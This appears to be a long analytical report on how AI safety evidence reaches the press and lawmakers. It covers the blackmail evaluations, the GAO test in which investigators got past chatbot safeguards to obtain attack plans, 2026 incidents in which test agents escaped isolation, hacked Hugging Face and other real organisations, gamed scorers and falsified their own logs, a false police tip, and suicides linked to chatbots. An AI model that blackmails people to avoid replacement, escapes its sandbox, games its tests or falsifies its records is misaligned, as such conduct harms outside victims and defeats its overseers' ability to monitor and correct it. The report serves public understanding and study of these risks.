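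The first news reports mentioned the test setting in the text but left it out of the headline. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) described a general ability in its headline and explained in the article that the emails were fictional. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, mentioned a "fictional test" in the summary just below the headline. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened by saying that an AI model could blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use" that ability, and introduced the fictional company in the next sentence. The headline of Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* also misidentified the victim, who was a character in the emails rather than one of Claude's creators at Anthropic.

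These articles made clear within a few paragraphs that the AI's blackmail happened in a test, but someone who saw only the headlines would have thought it was real.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included the 84% figure and the word "rollouts" in its headline. The wording is accurate, but many readers probably know a rollout as a product launch. The headline also included a finding that Claude engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model. Apollo Research, an outside organisation hired by Anthropic, had made that finding about an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic attributed much of the result to a severe fault in that snapshot, which was too ready to obey harmful instructions.

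A month later Anthropic published a follow-up on 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to let a fictional executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived".

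The researchers themselves generalised from these results, writing that the consistency across companies pointed to "a more fundamental risk" from AI agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf. The follow-up is good evidence that the behaviour was not peculiar to Claude, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because every model faced the same kind of artificial choice. The researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer more alternatives.

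The rate also depends on the details of the test, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. Claude Opus 4's rate was 84% in the system card and 96% in the follow-up.

### A question about bank records

In June 2025 Jack Clark, then Anthropic's head of policy, mentioned the blackmail findings in his opening statement at a House hearing on competition with China. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, later asked him about them, saying that Claude had "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer".

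In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi worked from a video of the hearing and quoted a write-up by the analyst Peter Wildeford. In that write-up, Wildeford put his own phrases "an Anthropic paper" and "in a test scenario" next to Dunn's words, so it is unclear whether Dunn told his listeners that the story came from a test.

Dunn also asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. According to thezvi, Clark said no, because Anthropic publishes this research, and called for more of it and for close study of Chinese models. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better, but thank you for your answer."

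Dunn's doubt was reasonable. Publishing a failure helps other people look for it, but it doesn't show how likely a chatbot is to threaten a congressman. Thezvi agreed with Clark's "no" but made the same objection to his reasoning. Anthropic's system card contained a more relevant answer, which was that the researchers had struggled to produce the behaviour and had seen no sign of it in ordinary use. The reported exchange includes neither that answer nor the fact that Claude had no better option in the test, so Dunn had to judge for himself how closely a model at an invented company resembled one with access to his bank account.

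### Two hundred revisions

About a year later, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the most specific attack on the test while responding on television to claims about Anthropic's research. Betsy Atkins, the chair of Google Cloud's advisory board, had also discussed the research. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes her as saying that "every single one" of the models had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". This describes the original blackmail test poorly, because the researchers gave Claude access to the emails.

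Sacks said the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get their headline. Anthropic's account of the blackmail scenario gives no number of revisions. Elsewhere in its assessment, the company mentions "dozens of task variants" across several kinds of self-preservation test, which is a different count. Sacks may have had another source, but Fox Business doesn't cite one, so the figure of 200 remains unconfirmed.

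If he was right, the 84% could be badly misleading. If the first 199 versions had produced no blackmail and only the last reached 84%, the average over all 200 would be 0.42%. But if the earliest versions already produced blackmail in half the runs, and the researchers spent the rest of their time making the emails more believable, the 200 revisions would be a sign of care. The number of revisions doesn't show which happened, but the results of the discarded versions could, and Anthropic could publish them.

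Sacks's complaint cannot fully explain the follow-up's results. Even if researchers had adjusted a scenario until it worked on Claude, that alone would not make models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek respond the same way. The models may share a weakness, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

Sacks also said that blackmail was "really the only logical result" of the setup, which overstates a good point. The researchers made blackmail more likely by removing every other way for Claude to improve its chances of survival and by prompting it to think about its goals. But Claude could still accept its replacement, and in 16% of runs it did not resort to blackmail.

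His last argument was that a year had passed without any examples "in the wild". That is relevant evidence, but he did not say who had looked for them. A victim might keep quiet, and outsiders cannot search AI companies' records of private conversations. He also made the remark before the disclosures of summer 2026. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that models had taken actions against real people and organisations during security tests. Those actions were not the blackmail he was discussing, but they make it harder to assume that bad behaviour in a test will have no effect outside it.

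### The swan and the chimpanzee

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, criticizes how researchers interpret AI models' behavior. It compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird". Her admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have been signing separately for the water and the bird. Herbert Terrace had raised hopes that another chimpanzee, Nim, could learn language, but after studying recordings he concluded that Nim's teachers had unintentionally prompted many of his signs.

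Summerfield and colleagues saw three of the same faults in research on scheming: it relied too much on anecdotes, was too quick to see human traits in AI, and had too little theory about what would count as evidence. They recommended that the research continue, but with more rigor.

Anthropic repeated the blackmail scenario and counted the results, so the complaint about anecdotes applies better to the headlines than to the test. The complaint about attributing human traits to models applies to both. Anthropic's researchers wrote that models had "calculated" harmful behaviour "as the optimal path", and Fox Business described a model as unafraid. A language model can produce a sentence about protecting itself without wanting anything. The test's emails, which include a secret affair and an imminent deadline, also read like the opening of a thriller, and a model trained on human writing may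 continue them as a thriller would.

The two explanations predict different results, although an email exposing an affair would do the same damage under either. If the model is continuing a plot, blackmail should become less common when researchers make the emails duller but keep the threat of replacement. If it is protecting itself, blackmail should depend mainly on the threat. Researchers could vary the emails and the threat separately and compare the rates, much as Charles and Kendall varied the stories attached to their table of symbols. Without such a comparison, "Claude wanted to survive" is one interpretation of the finding that it blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs.

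### Why researchers arrange failures

The best reply to Sacks is that safety tests are supposed to produce failures before customers encounter them. Engineers crash cars on purpose, and nobody dismisses the results because the crash was staged. By this reasoning, the blackmail test left the model no better options because the researchers wanted to know what it would do without them.

Anthropic's system card describes tests in which early candidate versions of Claude Opus 4 readily went along with requests such as planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic changed the training over several rounds, including restoring a relevant dataset it had left out by accident, and then judged the problem largely solved. The testers might have missed the fault if they had avoided artificial requests that ordinary customers rarely make.

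The comparison with cars also supports part of Sacks's complaint. Crash tests normally follow a fixed procedure so that results can be compared between cars. If engineers had to try 200 angles before a door came off, buyers would want to know about the other 199 crashes. No carmaker would present the share of test crashes in which a door came off as the share of drivers who would lose one. The reply justifies running the test, but not publishing a headline that doesn't mention it.

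### A demonstration and a watchdog

Lawmakers also see tests directly. In April 2026, House members watched a demonstration in which a mainstream model refused requests and a second model, with its refusals removed, answered them. Zelizer's experiments showed that briefings can influence some legislators, so it matters what they conclude from such a contrast.

This test showed that altering a model can remove its refusals. That matters for lawmakers because a rule that only requires developers to add refusals would do little about altered copies. The test could not show how many people use such copies, or whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm. A lawmaker who cited it as proof that "AI" answers dangerous questions would be describing only the altered copy and leaving out the model that refused.

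The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, did get dangerous answers from mainstream products in a test requested by Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators posed as ordinary users that spring and tried to get attack plans from the four most-used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked two platforms, chosen at random, about a bombing intended to kill many people and the other two about an attack on the electrical grid.

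All four platforms produced plans in under 12 hours. Their safeguards activated first, for example by refusing, deleting information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them each time. The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that the checks found some errors, such as roads in the wrong place. GAO said the information was not new, but the platforms had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

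That last comparison could be the most important result, because the information was available without AI. It is also the hardest to assess, since GAO's summary of its method does not mention a second team that planned the same attacks without AI. Such a team would have shown how much time the platforms saved.

The report came out on 18 November 2026. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January, promised one of its first hearings would be about AI risks. She said the threat was "no longer theoretical", and that unless Congress acted it was "a question of when — not if" somebody would use AI to carry out a major attack.

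Her first statement is fair. GAO showed that the products could supply such plans. Outside the test, authorities cited in ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings.

The test can't support the forecast that an attack is a matter of "when, not if". A real attacker would also need materials, some skill and luck in avoiding the police, none of which the investigators tested. The forecast is also nearly impossible to refute, however many years pass without an attack, because it has no time limit.

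The number of tests was also small. According to ABC News, the investigators tried each platform once and did not reveal which one produced which plan. If such an attempt succeeded only half the time, all four tests would still succeed one time in 16. The results therefore don't show that the attempt always works, though a determined attacker could try again after a failure. One round of tests in a single spring could not support GAO's conclusion that misuse was "a growing risk". To show growth, the investigators would have to repeat the test on later models or find a trend in other evidence.

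The companies did not contradict the result. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, though it did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content out of an AI system. By November, Hassan was using a result from the spring to describe products that the companies had since changed. It is not known whether the changes would have stopped the investigators.

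Some coverage made the platforms sound more willing than they had been. In the headline of *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*, CBS News also wrote that they did so "when asked to", but left out the refusals. ABC News fit both "test" and "despite safeguards" into its headline.

### From a test to a rate

One run in which a model blackmails someone shows that it can, but showing that it never will is much harder. Even 300 runs in a row without blackmail don't rule out a true rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in 20.

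Neither kind of result gives the rate in everyday use. Estimating that rate from the blackmail test would require multiplying the 84% by the share of real conversations that put a model in the same position, with a replacement on the way, a damaging secret at hand and no better option. If that share were one in ten million, and models behaved as they did in the test, there would be about eight threats per 100 million conversations. If it were one in ten billion, there would be about eight per 100 billion. Both estimates use the same 84%, and the test gives no evidence for choosing between them. Blackmail in less extreme situations would add to either total.

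An evaluation cannot show what share of real conversations resemble its test, because the researchers choose the situation themselves. The companies could estimate that share by searching their records for similar conversations. For attack plans, they could count the people who ask for one and those who keep trying after the first refusal. The four companies in GAO's test hold records of refused requests and suspended accounts, and Hassan's committee could ask for them.

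## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026 several AI developers ran security tests that, like Anthropic's blackmail test, were supposed to involve only invented companies, but their models broke into the computers of real organisations. The security industry had been forecasting that AI agents would carry out whole attacks without a person directing each step, and in these cases the developers confirmed that their agents had done so.

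### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its monitoring had caught the intruder. By then, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company knew that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords or access keys), but had found no tampering with the models and datasets the public uses. It had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know whose model the intruder had used. It suggested that somebody had either tricked a commercial model into misbehaving or used a freely downloadable one without restrictions.

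Neither guess was right. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's later technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to files that the agents had stored outside the company, and these files included Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies' separate records matched, which is far better confirmation than CNN's readers have for the story of the Chinese ship.

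In the test, ExploitGym, an agent (here, a single run of a model) has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse so that it could measure how capable they were. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package server called Artifactory, and they got online through a flaw in it that its maker did not know about. They then collected credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets while processing it. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

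OpenAI had missed chances to prevent this. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving each other notes on the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity knocked out the server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Training may have encouraged the behaviour, because models sometimes received rewards after using unintended methods, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

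OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at its offices checking part of its account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about the automated scorer, so that they could fool it into passing them on impossible tasks. OpenAI had said in July that they broke in to get the test's solutions.

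The check had limits. OpenAI could remove confidential details, although METR said it had noted any important removals. The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read transcripts that were too long for people to get through.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described the incident as much larger than people had believed, comparing 700 agents with "one or two". But the number of agents does not measure the damage, and the agents did not fail independently, since they all ran on a small number of models and used the same message board.

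### One contractor, four AI companies

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes break-ins during exercises run with Irregular, a contractor that tests models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

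In one exercise, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows. According to a fuller assessment Anthropic published in September, the model also deleted records. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. Claude used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

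The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything, so the public record of these cases comes almost entirely from Anthropic. In September it disclosed a fourth case, from January, which it had found while gathering transcripts for METR to examine.

*A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) lists similar disclosures by other companies. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company during an Irregular test. In September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Gemini had guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Willison (2026) noted that an OpenAI model, also in an Irregular test, mistook a real website for an invented target with the same name and exploited it.

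The four companies' disclosures are closer to one piece of evidence than to four about how often tests leak onto the internet, because the same contractor was involved each time. They are better evidence about how models behave, since different companies' models all attacked real targets once they could reach them.

### Two per 100,000

Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, so the rate was about two incidents per 100,000 runs. Other figures from Anthropic give very different rates:

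| What the rate counts | Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the July review | 3 | 141,006 test runs | 2.1 per 100,000 |
| Runs involved in those incidents | 6 | 141,006 test runs | 4.3 per 100,000 |
| Runs involved in all four incidents | 7 | about 481 million transcripts | 1.5 per 100 million |
| Severely harmful acts by Mythos 5 in a simulated repeat of its incident | – | repeated runs | about 80 per 100 |

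The 481 million transcripts come from a wider search Anthropic ran after finding the fourth incident. Many are from tests unrelated to hacking, so the lower rate isn't evidence that the models are safer. The 80% comes from putting a model back into the situation where it had misbehaved, so it has the same limitation as the 84% from the blackmail test.

These rates don't measure the chance that a model will attack a real target once somebody has accidentally connected it to the internet. The 141,006 runs were those in which Claude "could have obtained" access, and few of them may have been connected. The six attacks would be a rate of one in a thousand if 6,000 runs had an open connection, and one in ten if only 60 did. The number of attacks found also depended on the search, because the July review left out the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

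### Security failure or misaligned conduct?

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had "escaped their sandbox", the isolated test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding had left the test environment connected to the internet. Both descriptions are accurate, because only OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier to get out.

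Even headlines that covered only the Hugging Face attack differed. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) made it sound as if the model had abandoned its task, when the agents were cheating to pass a test. *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (Claims Journal, 2026) is right that OpenAI's staff did not intend the attack, but "by mistake" is an odd description of agents that found and exploited one flaw after another.

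Critics in the industry blame many of the incidents on poor security at the AI companies, Ortutay reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes this case about Anthropic, blaming the supply chain for tests rather than four independent model failures. This criticism has considerable merit. Anthropic itself believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been properly isolated, and its models mostly got into the outside systems by basic means such as weak passwords.

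In July Anthropic leaned towards the same view, judging the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), because Claude had repeatedly described the targets as simulated in its written reasoning. In September Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It now judged the conduct misaligned, citing Claude's biased reasoning about the evidence and its recklessness in pursuing the task.

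Several experiments led to the change. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the computer output from its incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to settle on its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. With that evidence, the model acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when a line explicitly stated that the target was live on the public internet.

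If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less often. The Next Web's remark that the model "believed" its environment therefore repeats the part of Anthropic's July account that now has the least support. But the replays aren't conclusive, because they started partway through a run that had already gone wrong, and Anthropic warns that a model may simply continue the behaviour already in its transcript.

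The evidence of misalignment is stronger for OpenAI's agents, because they broke out of isolation themselves. METR found that they also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small, successful falsifications. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its cases. OpenAI also called its agents' behaviour misaligned, but in "an outlier scenario". It reported that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

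Neither company found a model pursuing an agenda unrelated to its test, though METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's incidents even with a reckless model. Isolation helps less with ordinary products, because customers connect agents to the internet on purpose. Those products have to rely on the model's own conduct and on safeguards that were switched off in these tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

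One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Calling it a major warning shot is reasonable, but whether it will be the last is a forecast, and nobody can predict how many warnings will follow from an investigation of one week in July.

### Medicare and other government websites

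On 24 September Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reports that he expressed "extreme concern" and that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to patient records. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the activity itself but did not tell the government until 10 September. Albanese complained about the delay, a specific grievance that these dates support.

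The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, but the agent reached "public and non-public files", according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. The intrusion was real but caused little known harm. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported Albanese's statement that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, but many Australians who saw only the headline would have thought of their own medical claims.

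Researchers at Transluce, an outside lab that studies AI behaviour, found some of the other activity by searching the public records of urlquery.net, a web security service. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports three attempts to hack public data providers, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The institute's website is different from the Medicare portal, so a count of Australian cases should list the two separately.

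A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described failed attempts by AI agents to break into a civil rights database at the US Department of Education and into Library and Archives Canada. The researchers had found no case of agents obtaining information that wasn't already public. They did not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, so who was responsible for them remains unresolved.

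OpenAI said on 25 September that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, and that it had found no evidence of a compromise. The headline of Moon (2026), *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, overstated the incident, because neither OpenAI nor Transluce had found that an agent got in. The Associated Press headline, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026), understated it, because "engaged with" also describes ordinary browsing and doesn't indicate a failed hack.

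Agents also misused some outside websites without breaking into them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that agents had exchanged messages on the site and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that agents had used more than ten other websites, but said this activity "did not amount to hacking". Counting these sites together with Hugging Face would equate leaving notes on a wiki with stealing private code.

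### The tip about an unsolved murder

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip about a homicide. The model had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it visited PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, and filled in a form saying that it might have information about a murder listed there. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

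Ortutay's timeline has the heading "Anthropic AI model submits false tip to Philadelphia police". The heading is defensible because the form was on a police website, but it suggests that detectives received the tip and may have acted on it. The text below it corrects that impression, but a retelling based only on the heading would make an embarrassing form submission sound like interference with a murder investigation.

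Anthropic's admission confirms the event, which supports the narrow general claim that an agent told to try things out on real web pages may send false statements to real people. Estimating how often this happens would also require knowing how many pages with forms the model visited. The single spam entry harmed no one, but a similar tip could do serious harm if it reached detectives and named somebody.

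### Letters, a subpoena and a "hoax"

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 21 other House Democrats wrote to Anthropic, requesting the logs of the incidents and asking 17 questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They also raised a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents running on Mythos 5 had reportedly tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

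In one question, the lawmakers challenged Anthropic's verdict of operational failure. They pointed out that it seemed to rest on Claude's written reasoning, and that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested the claim in any other way. Politicians often drop caveats from technical claims, but these lawmakers asked about one that Anthropic had left out. A month later Anthropic published other tests of the claim and withdrew the verdict.

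Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that Anthropic had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. He wanted to know which models and tests the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth a week later. He also objected that, without the logs, nobody outside Anthropic could check its assurance about the safeguards on released models. Anthropic has since published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to give METR wide access, which addresses part of his complaint.

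The lawmakers went beyond the evidence when they warned of serious implications for national security. The victims Anthropic had described were companies, and none was known to hold government secrets. The lawmakers also asked for a guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, which no developer could honestly give.

State officials can demand records by subpoena. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent one to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported.

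Senator Bernie Sanders drew on the incidents that month when he called for a pause in all AI development. The incidents are good grounds for stopping hacking tests until developers can contain those tests, but they only partly support a halt to all development, which also requires an argument about what more capable models would do. On 26 September, OpenAI announced a narrower pause, covering the training of its most advanced models.

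President Trump made an equally general claim on 14 September, when he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. The break-ins can't refute him, because a person can accept every fact about Hugging Face and still think extinction very unlikely. But a hoax is a deliberate deception, so calling the fears a hoax requires evidence that the people who voice them know they are false. The break-ins provide no such evidence. Hugging Face detected the attack before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and OpenAI then admitted its involvement, which led to a subpoena.

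## Suicides and delusions linked to chatbots

Hugging Face and OpenAI could each check the other's account of the July break-in against their own records. When a family blames a chatbot for a suicide, the death is certain and much of the conversation usually survives, but no record can show whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. Lawmakers have had to act, or decide not to, with that question open. (People in the United States who are thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and many other countries have similar services.)

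### Three deaths and their records

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* interviewed an unnamed widow. Her husband, a health researcher in his thirties with two children, had become extremely anxious about climate change. He spent his last six weeks confiding in "Eliza", a character on an app called Chai. She believed that without those conversations he would still be alive. She showed the newspaper messages in which the chatbot professed love for him and jealousy of her.

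Outsiders have seen only what she and the newspaper chose to publish. Reporters at Vice tried the app afterwards and easily got harmful answers about suicide, which confirmed that it had a dangerous fault but not that the fault caused his death. Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, was reacting to the interview, not presenting the results of an inquiry, when he called the death a serious precedent and said he wanted to establish who was responsible.

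Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an abusive relationship, and her complaint quoted the conversations. The character begged him in some messages not to hurt himself, but in the last it asked him to "come home", which looks like encouragement if the reader knows what he was planning and like role-play otherwise. Setzer had also been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Garcia alleged in her complaint that his decline began after he started using the app, but the decline might also have led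 him to use it more.

In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. Judges at that stage assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only that the companies could be liable if Garcia proved them. In January 2026, before Garcia had to prove her allegations, the companies agreed in principle to settle her suit and several others, Fortune (2026) reported. The terms were undisclosed, and the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen it.

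The most fully documented case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025. *Adam Raine called ChatGPT his ‘only friend.’* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that he began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was spending about four hours a day on it by March, according to his family. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In the transcripts they released, ChatGPT gave him information that could help him end his life. When he wrote that he wanted someone at home to notice and stop him, it advised him against letting them find out.

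OpenAI replied that Adam had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT, that his family had quoted selectively from his chats, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which may affect who is liable but doesn't show what influenced him.

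The 100 referrals are OpenAI's strongest point, and the count may well be accurate. But a reassuring number needs to be compared with a total as much as an alarming one does, and Adam exchanged messages with ChatGPT for hours a day over months. A chatbot can also recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in the next. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's online safety nonprofit, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation does not interrupt the harm.

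In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI that recent deaths, including a young Californian's, were unacceptable. They demanded better safeguards, although no trial had examined what caused the deaths.

The evidence of what the chatbot wrote was much better in Adam's case than in the earlier Belgian case, but the evidence of what difference the chatbot made had improved far less. All three deaths are confirmed, as are damaging messages in at least the two American cases. The companies in those cases have disputed the messages' meaning and completeness more than their existence. Whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths remains unresolved.

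### Parents in the Senate

On 16 September 2025 Matthew Raine, Adam's father, and Megan Garcia testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Unlike the briefers who had told senators about chemistry or blackmail, they had read the conversations themselves and were describing their own children. The email trials at Penn State suggest that lawmakers respond better to first-hand stories than to second-hand ones.

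In October Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. Medill (2026), a news service at Northwestern University, reported that the committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, after Hawley shared testimonials from families in the room. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* described the vote as "fueled by the families' tragic stories". That is plausible, but because the vote was unanimous, it is hard to tell which members the stories persuaded.

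*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, stated the parents' allegation as fact. It said the children of the parents watching the vote had died or harmed themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots". No court had found this. Setzer's case had ended without a finding, and Raine's had not reached one. The Fox headline kept the word "allegedly".

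The bill's ban on companions plainly covers the kind of character Setzer talked to. But Adam Raine used a general-purpose chatbot that he had opened for help with geometry, and whether it counts as a companion would depend on how regulators read a clause about simulating "interpersonal relationships or emotional interactions". Civil liberties groups call the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

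A rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, would give parents more control instead of banning a product, by requiring their consent for a minor's account and letting them supervise its use. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, as saying that companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and notify any parent whose account was linked to the child's. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT was already referring Adam to crisis services, so the referral requirement would have changed little for him, though notifying a parent might have changed a great deal.

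The Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act on 5 August 2026, along with a bill to stop companies advertising to minors through chatbots. The House had already passed its own children's safety package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. Its chatbot rule is much milder and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). By early August no version had passed both chambers.

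### California and the other states

California acted sooner, with a law on companion chatbots that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and that took effect in January 2026. Garcia had campaigned for the bill, which was by Steve Padilla, a state senator. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, tell users that the chatbot is not a person if they could mistake it for one, and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

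From July 2027, operators must also report how often they refer users to crisis services, a number that nobody outside the companies now has. Like OpenAI's figure for Adam, though, a count of referrals leaves out what else the chatbot wrote and what happened to the user.

On the day he signed that law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it could end up keeping minors from using conversational AI at all.

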